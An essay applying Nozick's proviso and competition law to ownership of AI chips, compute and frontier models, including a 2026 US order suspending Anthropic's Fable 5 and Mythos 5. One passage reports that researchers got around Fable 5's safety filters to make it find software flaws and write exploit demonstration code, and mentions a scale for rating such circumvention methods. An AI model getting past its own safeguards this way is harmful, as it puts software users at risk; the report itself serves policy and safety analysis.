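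If the five hyperscalers acted together, the threshold would be much lower. They own 71 of the 100 units, so everyone else has 29. If essential uses took more than 29 units, a joint refusal would leave someone without compute. No hyperscaler could do this alone while essential uses stayed below 75 units.

In 2026 essential uses are probably far below either threshold. Owners could also move a great deal of compute from choosing advertisements to keeping hospitals open, but they would have to agree to do so. An owner who kept using its chips to choose advertisements while people died for lack of compute would hardly have provided an alternative.

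An agreement to turn the same people away would clearly make several owners count as one, but it is harder to say what else would. If every AI company separately decided that customers in a poor region were not worth serving, the people there would have no supplier. As with the separate owners of Ruth and Sami's land, the lack of an agreement would matter on a narrow reading of Nozick but not on Milburn's.

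A few companies can also watch one another's prices and all charge more without discussing it. This may be bad for customers without breaching Nozick's proviso.

The number of companies offering frontier models can also make the supply look more varied than it is, because separate companies may depend on the same owner's chips or computing power. Google has its own frontier model, supplies much of Anthropic's compute and plans to sell chips to OpenAI. If Google stopped supplying both rivals, services that appeared independent might shrink at the same time. Both companies could probably continue in some form, since Anthropic also rents compute from Amazon, and OpenAI rents it from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

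### Why the first link may matter most

Suppose four developers can each rent from any of five cloud companies, giving customers twenty combinations of model and data centre. If every combination needs chips from factories that use ASML's EUV machines, one refusal by ASML to supply those factories could eventually affect all twenty. A fifth developer would add five combinations without reducing the dependence on ASML.

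Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could take the gains that model companies lose to competition. They name ASML and TSMC as possible examples, and regard those companies' markets as substantially more concentrated than the market for models. But they do not predict how either company will fare as demand grows.

If ASML refused to sell its machines, it would take much longer to affect the public than if a model company refused service. If OpenAI closed a customer's account, the customer would lose the service immediately but could often switch to another the same day. Without new machines from ASML, TSMC could keep using those it had, as long as someone could maintain them, and data centres could keep running their chips. A shortage would develop as equipment failed or as people needed more compute than the existing factories could provide.

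The delay protects people only if a substitute arrives in time. Suppose existing machines could meet essential needs for six years, but a rival to ASML needed twelve years to emerge. People would notice no shortage at first, then go six years without enough chips. If a model company kept a four-month lead, they would wait far less for a substitute.

Even then, ASML could argue in its defence that it made the machines. A company that owned the only deposit of a mineral needed for every EUV machine would be just as hard to avoid, but it couldn't claim to have made the mineral. If others could otherwise have mined the deposit, and people needed the resulting chips to live, the company would be much closer to the man with the last water hole.

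## Access closed by governments or withheld for safety

Export controls, rather than ASML's prices, prevent Chinese chipmakers from buying its EUV machines. Nozick would not have been surprised that a state blocked the sale, since he blamed past wrongs by states for people's worries about the proviso. If he was right that a free market would never breach the proviso, it gives governments few occasions to interfere with property.

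### The exception for force

Nozick recognised that one kind of business tends towards monopoly even in a free market. In the first part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines people without a government who pay private protective agencies to defend them and enforce their rights. These agencies compete for customers, as bakers do, but they also come into conflict when their clients quarrel. If one agency usually wins, the clients of the others are badly protected and have a reason to switch to it. Their money makes it stronger, until it dominates the area. Nozick thought that "a similar tale cannot be told about other businesses".

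The difference is that protection becomes less effective when other people's protection gets stronger, whereas a loaf feeds a family just as well when the neighbours have better bread. An agency with a strength of 80 protects its clients well against an opponent with a strength of 60, but badly against one with 100.

AI that can attack or defend computers is partly like protection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that AI models were now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". A farm may manage with a model that is four months old, but a bank may not if its attackers have the newest one. The bank would then need the best model, and the argument for a natural monopoly requires customers to have that need.

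But AI companies do not fight one another on their customers' behalf, and a single well-equipped team can repair software for everyone who uses it. The exception would fit better if a company used its strongest model to disable its rivals' systems, because it would be winning customers by force. At present the exception fits states better than companies. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use the company's Mythos model against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A state can also close access to a model without owning any part of it, as the US government did in June 2026.

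### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that redirected risky requests, such as those about cybersecurity, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic removed some of these safeguards from Claude Mythos 5 and released it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity.

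Three days later, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that suspended access to both versions for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export-control powers in this way.

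The government feared that users could get around Fable 5's filters. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in making the danger look small, but other researchers with the Amazon report could check this claim.

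The government relaxed the order in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small group of defenders |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations |

The figure of more than 100 comes from *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). After the approval, Anthropic still had to restore each organisation's access.

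Some organisations kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had been sharing with selected companies and agencies since April. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco kept this preview during the shutdown. Anthropic had also offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the directive ended that offer within days, cutting off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that the EU then had to negotiate with the American government to get an American company's product.

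Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June with conditions attached. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick also wrote in his letter that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

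### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI showed government officials its new GPT-5.6 models before launch, and they requested, but did not order, a delay to the public release. On 26 June, OpenAI began a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the government had approved the partners. The general release followed in July.

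OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but said the process should not become the long-term default. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the company's complaint that such a process "keeps the best tools" from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

A company may not feel free to refuse a request from a government that has just shut down its rival's product. Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). But fear of a similar order cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's product was shut down.

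### Did anyone fall below the baseline?

The shutdown probably put nobody below Nozick's baseline. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it the way Hana's farm depended on its model. Customers could go back to Opus 4.8 or use a competitor's service, and anyone with suitable hardware could run an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7.

Cyber defenders lost more. More than a hundred executives wrote to the government that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the restriction shortened the limited time defenders had to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI. These are serious complaints, but a defender who goes back to last month's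 tools has lost only an improvement. Someone would fall below the baseline only if attackers disabled something people need to live, through a flaw that defenders would have repaired with the model.

The order also covered only one company's models, but after OpenAI agreed to the government's request, the newest models of two leading developers were closed to the general public at the same time for about five days. Nozick's limit applies to owners who coordinate to shut people out. A government can produce the same result by giving each owner the same instruction, even if the owners never speak. If it did this with every model able to keep a hospital running, patients would lose access to the total supply even though each company owned only part of it.

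Competition would also do less to end a shortage caused by a government order. If one company withholds a model, a rival can release an equally good one, and open-weight developers catch up in about four months on average. An order to the whole industry stops the rivals too. A US order would not reach every developer, since the government cannot recall copies of a Chinese model that people have already downloaded, but US allies might hesitate to run their hospitals on a Chinese model.

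These events give Nozick's view of markets and states only modest support. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to anyone who would pay until the state intervened, much as he would have predicted. But the company had kept Mythos Preview from most of the world for two months without any government order. The state's action may also have been permissible by his standards, because even a minimal state may protect people from attack.

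### Who answers for the loss?

The government stopped Anthropic from serving willing customers but did not appropriate Fable 5, so under Nozick's theory those customers can object to the interference with a free exchange without relying on the proviso. Anthropic, as the maker, can argue that customers would not have had Fable 5 without it. The government cannot use this defence, because customers would have had Fable 5 if it had not issued the directive.

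Nozick allowed people to forbid some risky activities for their own safety, provided they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. For example, a man with epilepsy may have to stop driving because he might have a seizure at the wheel. Those who stop him should compensate him for the disruption to his ordinary life, perhaps by paying for taxis. In a note to his discussion of the proviso, Nozick adds that this principle covers only the disadvantages a ban causes, and that those who impose the ban owe the compensation.

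By this reasoning, the US government would be responsible for the directive even though Anthropic carried it out. Suppose a hospital in Lisbon paid 40 a month for Fable 5 to check its software, and after the shutdown had to pay consultants 100 a month for the same work. The government would owe the hospital 60 a month, or 38 for nineteen days. It would owe nothing to someone who only had to wait for a more capable chatbot. The hospital's location outside the US should make no difference, because Nozick derived the principle from what people may do to one another before any state exists.

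Responsibility for American customers' losses is harder to assign. The directive did not mention them, and Anthropic cut them off because it could not tell them apart from foreigners. It had little choice on the evening of 12 June. Anthropic would have been more responsible if the government had given six months' notice and the company had still not built a way to check nationality.

Responsibility became even less clear after the controls ended. ENISA did not receive Mythos 5 until September, and it still did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the two sides had spent months negotiating the kind and extent of access. But Anthropic was also coordinating with a government that could reimpose the controls, so an outsider cannot easily tell who was holding up the agreement. The delay mattered less because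 ENISA had already received a cybersecurity model from OpenAI (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

### Models that companies withhold themselves

Anthropic's own restrictions are easier to judge. It first gave Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026), and later to about 200, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. They were to use it to repair flaws in their own software before attackers could find them. Surprisingly, the main US cyber-defence agency, CISA, had no access in April, although other parts of the government did, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

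Leaving CISA out may have been unwise, but it did not breach the proviso. Anthropic made the model, so it could refuse access on the same grounds as the drug researcher. Nobody lost the use of anything they would otherwise have had, and people outside the programme could benefit when its members repaired software that everyone uses.

Fable 5's filters withhold even less. Anthropic reported at launch that they affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and in those sessions the customer still got an answer from Opus 4.8. If a session with Fable 5 is worth 100 to a customer and one with Opus 4.8 is worth 70, customers lose less than 1.5 per session on average. The loss grew somewhat after June, because the filter Anthropic added in response to the Amazon report also blocks more harmless requests. Security researchers lose much more than other customers, since their ordinary work looks most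 like an attack.

At the end of November the company went further and announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model so that it could first improve safety and security (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The delay would last six weeks or more and was not caused by a security incident, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

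The delay makes customers wait for an improvement but does not take away a model they already use. Amodei writes that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that delays also risks losing its lead. Competition therefore limits both how long one company's caution can keep a capability from the public and how much that caution can improve safety.

Some safety researchers want a pause in AI development that competition could not undo. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) calls Anthropic's plans a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants AI research and development to pause while governments try to negotiate an international agreement.

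Unlike a company's decision to wait, such an agreement to pause would require governments to stop people who had built equally good models independently. Nozick wanted independent inventors to be free to use and sell their work, so he could accept the pause only as a ban on a risky activity. Those who imposed it would owe compensation to anyone it put at a disadvantage.

### Danger to other people

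Nozick did not say whether the owner of the last water hole may turn away someone who is dangerous. Suppose a traveller has a disease that would infect everyone who drank after him. The owner may surely keep him from the edge of the water, because the danger to the others justifies controlling how he gets it. But that danger does not excuse letting him die of thirst when she can leave a full bucket outside the fence.

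AI companies can often do something similar. People who need safe software can install a repair without using the model that found the flaw, and a patient who needs a scan read does not need a model that will also write attack code. The difficult cases are those in which someone needs the dangerous ability itself. A water company's engineers, for example, might have to test a real attack on its systems to learn how to stop it. Giving a few vetted engineers supervised access would be the closest equivalent to a bucket.

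By this standard, nationality is a poor test of danger. The June directive excluded foreign engineers who had helped build the model and a European agency that wanted it for defence, but it did not exclude American criminals. The government could reply that it was mainly worried about foreign militaries and intelligence services, and that export controls are the legal tool it has against them. That might justify keeping the model from particular states, but it is a much weaker reason to exclude every foreigner. Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about the risks.

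The legal scholar Kevin Frazier draws on Locke to make a more general objection to limits on using AI. A Lockean argument of this kind can start from the idea that people own their labour and must be free to support themselves by it. If AI makes Hana ten times as productive, forbidding her to use it takes away most of what she could have produced.

This argument is strongest against a state that forbids people to run a model on their own computers or to buy access from a willing seller. It gives nobody a claim to Mythos 5, because a right to use one's own tools doesn't include a right to use Anthropic's. Locke also held that nobody may harm another person's life, health, liberty or possessions, so even on his principles the case against restricting a particular use depends largely on how likely that use is to hurt someone.

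Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, opposes safety policies that concentrate access to AI. One reason to oppose them is that whoever draws up the list of trusted users decides whose systems become safe first. The first lists, in 2026, favoured large American companies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Bloomberg Government that AI companies would start "competing for political favors" instead of for customers. The proviso covers this kind of power only if it leaves someone below the baseline, but people can have good reason to resist such power even when it doesn't.

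The case for restricting access to Mythos 5 is that a limited release gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get a comparable model. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and no developer can make filters that nobody will ever get around. Suppose widely used software contains 1,000 serious flaws, and 200 trusted organisations can together repair 50 a week. If a comparable model becomes public after sixteen weeks, 200 flaws will remain, instead of the 1,000 that attackers could have started on if Mythos 5 had been released to everyone on the first day.

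These numbers are invented, and they can also support a longer list. If 2,000 organisations could repair 100 flaws a week, they would finish in ten weeks. But each new member is another way for an attacker to get in. If each of *n* organisations independently has a probability *p* of letting that happen, the chance of at least one leak is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is 18% for 200 organisations and 86% for 2,000. A good list would therefore include the organisations that can repair the most software for the risk they add, and CISA seems to be one of them.

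Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process. After the shutdown it began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for rating methods of getting around a model's filters. The scale measures how much a method adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily they could learn of it. The method in the Amazon report would score low on the first measure if weaker models could find the same flaws. The scale would also be used to judge the companies drafting it, which is a good reason for a public body to set the final version.

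## How competition law tests for an essential input

Under competition law (called antitrust law in the United States), the owner of something that rivals need and cannot duplicate may have to let them use it. Lawyers call such a thing an essential facility. Courts were deciding when companies must share railway bridges and telephone lines long before the question arose for AI. In these cases, judges have had to settle details that Nozick left open, such as how hard a thing must be to copy and what counts as a good reason for refusing to share it.

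### Every way into St Louis

The earliest leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), is close to Nozick's example of someone who buys up all the water holes. Twenty-four railways met at St Louis, but none ran through the city. The Mississippi blocked trains from the east, and trains from the west had to use a narrow valley that was already full. Three separate systems carried trains across the river: the Eads Bridge, the Merchants' Bridge and the Wiggins ferry, each with its own connecting tracks. In 1889 the financier Jay Gould and a group of railway companies set up the Terminal company, which gradually gained control of all three.

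Congress had tried to keep the Merchants' Bridge independent by barring the owners of other bridge companies from buying its shares, but later dropped the rule. The ferry was harder to get because another railway, the Rock Island, also wanted it, and the bidding pushed the ferry company's shares to an abnormal price. Nozick expected rising prices to stop people from cornering a supply, but here the rivals stopped bidding and the Terminal company's owners let the Rock Island join them.

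By the time of the case, fourteen railways owned the Terminal company, and each could veto a new member. Any railway could use the bridges if it paid the toll, but the company owned the tracks leading to them. The Court described those tracks as "just outside the gateway", so access to the bridges did not help a railway that could not use the tracks.

The Supreme Court said railways may ordinarily combine their terminals and keep others out, because the others can build their own. It ruled against the Terminal company largely because the river and hills made building another terminal impractical. The owners had to admit any railway that wanted to become a joint owner, on fair terms, and let railways that didn't join use the tracks on terms as close as possible to the owners' own. If the owners failed to agree on a suitable plan, the lower court was to break up the company.

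Outsiders were apparently already using the tracks at the same charges as the owners, but the Court objected that nothing entitled them to do so. That objection is closer to Layman's worry about living at someone else's discretion than to Nozick's test, which a generous monopolist passes. The Court also condemned some extra charges on local traffic.

### Four factors

The most widely used version of the US test comes from the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), a decision by a federal appeals court. MCI competed with AT&T in long-distance calls, but it needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers' telephones. AT&T refused some of the connections. It supplied others under a court order, then dismantled them as soon as a higher court lifted the order. The Seventh Circuit listed four things that a company in MCI's position must prove:

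1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI met the second condition because a rival network would have needed millions of miles of cable, and regulators would not have approved such a wasteful copy. It met the fourth because AT&T had no legitimate business or technical reason to refuse. MCI did not ask for priority over AT&T's own customers, or for AT&T to abandon its network. The jury also saw internal AT&T documents that discussed "buying time" through "delaying tactics".

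The court's reason for the rule was that a company with a monopoly at one stage of production can use it to gain a monopoly at another. AT&T could use its control of local lines to keep rivals out of the long-distance market. The rule therefore protects competitors first, and their customers only indirectly.

### The Supreme Court's doubts

The U.S. Supreme Court has never adopted the four factors. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), AT&T and other competitors needed access to Verizon's local network in New York. A 1996 law required Verizon to share the network, but Verizon left many of their orders unfilled. Regulators made Verizon pay $3 million to the government and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T then sued Verizon under antitrust law and lost.

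Justice Antonin Scalia neither recognised nor rejected the essential-facilities doctrine in his opinion, but wrote that it serves no purpose where access already exists. He also gave reasons to be wary of it. If companies have to share what they build, they and their rivals may invest less. Judges would have to act as "central planners" who set prices and terms, and competitors forced to negotiate with each other may collude. He added that charging a monopoly price is lawful in itself, because the chance to do so attracts investment.

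He left room for a narrow exception, based on a dispute between ski resorts. A company with three of the four mountains at Aspen stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that owner lift tickets for its three mountains, even at full retail price. A company that turns down such an offer seems to be giving up profit now to weaken a competitor. Verizon, by contrast, had never chosen to rent out parts of its network.

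Scalia also set the St Louis case apart because it involved several companies acting together. A court can order such a group to admit the outsider on the same terms as its members, without working out a competitive price. Nozick's limit also covers owners who coordinate, but he did not treat them more strictly than a single owner.

American lawyers still disagree about whether the doctrine has a future. In CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023), John Taladay compares it to a zombie and notes that some federal appeals courts never adopted it. Nikolas Guggenberger replies in the same issue that many objections to the doctrine rest on myths, including the claim that a monopolist has no reason to take over neighbouring markets.

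### From newspapers to dashboards

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies to abuse their position. The main precedent on refusing access is *Bronner* (1998), in which an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted a larger rival to deliver its paper through the rival's home-delivery network. According to Van Bael & Bellis (2025), a law firm, the Court of Justice held that a dominant company has a duty to deal only if access is indispensable for the company seeking it to compete, the refusal is likely to eliminate competition, and the refusal has no objective justification.

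The Court narrowed this rule in February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel wanted Android Auto to work with JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations. Google refused, and in 2021 Italy's competition authority fined it more than €100 million, according to Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025). Google argued that JuicePass could hardly need Android Auto, because a growing number of drivers used the app without it.

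The Court answered that access need not be indispensable if a dominant company developed a digital platform for other companies to use as well as for itself. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains that the Court distinguished Android Auto from the newspaper's delivery network on this basis. Google could still refuse an app if it had no template for that type of app and making the app compatible would threaten the platform's security or integrity, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025).

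*Landmark Judgment in Refusal to Deal Doctrine* argues that the new rule should not extend beyond digital platforms, and points out that it is unclear how to tell whether a company developed a platform for others. AI would raise this problem quickly. Mythos 5 went to a short list of approved organisations, so it falls between a model that anyone can pay to use, which is plainly for outsiders, and one that never leaves the company's own research department, which is not. The rule could also discourage companies from giving outsiders access to their models, since a company that has never done so would keep the protection of *Bronner*.

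### The four factors in AI

No court has applied the *MCI* factors to a frontier model in the cases above, but we can set them beside the market as it stood in 2026:

| Factor | A frontier model | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Control by a monopolist | Several companies sell models of similar ability | Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter |
| No practical way to duplicate it | Open-weight models catch up in about four months | New data centres need scarce chips and electricity |
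| Denial of use | Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf in 2025 | Some owners rent to competitors, as SpaceX does to Anthropic |
| Feasibility of sharing | Easy through an online service, if there are enough chips | Hard when every chip is busy |

A claim would fail on the first factor in both columns. Taladay writes that American courts typically expect a monopolist to have more than 70% of the market and almost never find monopoly power below 50%. Windsurf could show that Anthropic had denied it access, but not that Anthropic was a monopolist.

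If one company came to dominate, the fourth factor would matter more. The Seventh Circuit cited an earlier case in which a shortage of space could justify turning someone away, and a data-centre owner with no spare chips could make a similar argument. It also matters what the court orders the company to share. An order to restore a customer's account concerns a service the company already sells, like the lift tickets at Aspen. An order to hand over the model's weights would be closer to Verizon's case, because the company never offered them to anyone. That order also could not be reversed once the weights had spread.

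ASML meets the first two factors most easily. But it does not make chips, so a chipmaker it refused to supply would be a customer, not a competitor, and ASML would not gain a second monopoly by refusing. The *MCI* test is therefore a poor fit for the company in the supply chain that comes closest to having the total supply.

### Chips in a shortage

Nvidia's market share is large enough to support a competition-law claim, and it has also invested in some of its customers. Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, writes in the online magazine ProMarket that these include OpenAI, xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. When demand for chips exceeds supply, Nvidia could favour these companies over their competitors. Jing says there is no public evidence that it has done so.

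Jing argues that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would even require such favouritism. That seems too strong, because turning away customers who would pay more could cost Nvidia more than its investments gained. Jing accepts that *Trinko* makes a lawsuit difficult. A company that Nvidia turned away would have to show that Nvidia gave up profitable sales only to harm a competitor.

A shortage makes it especially hard to prove that a supplier sacrificed profit to hurt a competitor. Suppose Nvidia has one chip left and two buyers, OpenAI, in which it has invested, and a competitor of OpenAI. If each offers $30,000, Nvidia loses no money by favouring OpenAI. A court would see a sacrifice only if the competitor had offered more, say $33,000, and Nvidia had still refused. Nvidia could therefore do great damage to the competitor without leaving the kind of evidence that decided the Aspen case.

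### How strict should the test be?

Zapata Sevilla (2024), in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, argues that European courts should only rarely order access to general-purpose models. He expects problems mainly with the most capable models with the widest uses, since smaller and open models are easier to replace. He thinks a court should find an abuse only if nothing but a wish to shut out all competition explains the company's refusal, and that it should rely on objective evidence, as in the Aspen case.

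His main reason is that companies won't take expensive risks unless they expect large profits from success. Looking only at a successful product makes those profits seem excessive, because it leaves out failures such as Windows Phone and Google Plus. If a company tries four projects at a cost of 10 each and only one succeeds, that one has to earn 40 for the company to break even. If the company were ordered to share it at a price based on its own cost of 10, the company would lose money on the four projects overall.

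This is a good argument against cheap access on demand, but it does not justify such a strict test. A court could let the company charge a price that covers its failures. AI companies can also nearly always give another explanation for a refusal, such as a shortage of chips or the danger of misuse, so few refusals would fail Zapata Sevilla's test. In an earlier case against Microsoft, the European Commission reasoned that innovation by other companies would make up for the harm to Microsoft's incentives.

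The Android Auto judgment came after the article and may weaken its position. Zapata Sevilla argues that general-purpose models are becoming platforms where developers and users meet. If a court agreed, a dominant model company might have to give access even to developers who could manage without it. He had already noticed that European courts were moving away from indispensability, so he wanted them to focus on the reasons for a refusal.

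He also warns against new laws that require access, partly because they make it easier for European courts to find an abuse. Where a law already obliges a company to share, those courts no longer ask whether access is indispensable. In the United States, by contrast, *Trinko* makes an antitrust claim less likely to succeed where a law already provides access.

Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, worry less about open refusals than about less visible harm, which they expect from a company that sells access to its model and also competes with its customers. Such a company could answer those customers' requests more slowly, keep the best features for its own products, or have its AI agent choose the company's services when a user asks for help. It might prefer to keep competitors "living but not thriving", because their products make the model more useful.

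Under one proposal, running a model would count as "cognitive infrastructure" if three conditions hold. Other companies' products must depend on the model so heavily that switching would be costly or make them worse. The company that controls the model must compete with those products, and it must be able to disadvantage them by means other than price. A rival would not have to show that the model is indispensable.

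A company in this position would have to give outsiders service as good as its own products receive, keep records that let auditors check how its AI chooses between services, and offer similar customers similar terms. For the first duty, the authors suggest investigating a lasting gap of more than about 15% in the slowest response times over seven days, after allowing for differences such as region and the level of service the customer pays for. If 95% of requests from the company's own assistant were answered within 2 seconds, and 95% of those from a rival's assistant within 2.4 seconds, the gap would be 20%. The company could still show that the gap had an innocent cause, such as running its assistant in the same building as the model.

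Besanson and Celani have not tested this on real services, but regular audits are a practical answer to Scalia's worry that judges would have to supervise every detail. Equal treatment also lets regulators avoid part of Hamowy's question about what price is reasonable. Equal treatment worked fairly well in St Louis, because the owners paid the same charges as outsiders and the Terminal company paid no dividends. It works less well when one company owns both the model and a competing product.

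Suppose a company charges 100 for access to a model that costs it 10 to run, and charges its own farming app the same. Its app and a rival's each sell for 110 and have other costs of 20. The rival loses 10 on each sale. The company's app records the same loss, but its 100 goes to the company itself, which therefore earns 80 per sale overall. European law can treat this as a separate abuse, called a margin squeeze, without proof that access was indispensable.

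### Where the law and the proviso differ

The two rules also differ in whom they protect and when they apply:

| | Competition law on refusing access | Nozick's proviso |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Competitors, and customers as a group | Each person who would otherwise fall below the baseline |
| What triggers it | Conduct by a dominant company that harms competition | Ownership that takes away a use people would otherwise have had |
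| An owner who became the only one by luck | May keep the monopoly and charge a high price, but may have to deal with rivals | Keeps the property, but cannot shut out people who need it |
| An owner who made the thing | May still have to share it | May usually refuse |

The owner of the last water hole is the clearest example of the difference in the third row. Under US law it is not illegal to become a monopolist through "historic accident", so the drought would not make him a wrongdoer. Nozick agreed, but his limit would still bind the owner, whether or not the owner had a competitor to harm.

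The fourth row shows why competition law can apply to AI companies that Nozick's proviso does not restrict. AT&T built much of its network and Google built Android Auto, but neither could win its case on that ground alone. Judges treat the effort of building something as a reason to be careful about ordering the owner to share it, while for Nozick that effort can be enough to justify the owner's refusal.

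An AI company could breach the proviso even where the legal claim against it would fail. Suppose an earthquake destroys all but one of the sites in Hana's region where anyone could run a large model. The remaining site has room to serve everybody, but the company that owns it makes the most money by charging 1,200 a month, which banks will pay. Access is worth only 1,000 a month to Hana, so she goes without it, loses her farm and has no other way to live. If the site were open to all, someone would serve her for 60 a month.

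The owner has breached the proviso, because its control of the site has left Hana far below her baseline. But the owner gained its monopoly by accident, sells to anyone who pays and competes with none of its customers, so she would almost certainly lose under the US test. In Europe she could instead challenge the price, because Article 102 also forbids unfair prices.

Suppose a company trains a model so good that it wins 85% of the market, and a small firm builds coding software on it. No other model would let the firm compete. The company launches its own coding software, cuts the firm off and refuses the firm's offer to pay the full public price. The firm closes, but its staff find other work and its customers switch to the company's product. An American court could find this unlawful because it closely resembles the Aspen case, and the firm might have an even stronger claim in Europe.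 But the firm has no complaint under the proviso, because the model would not have existed without the company and nobody has fallen below the baseline.
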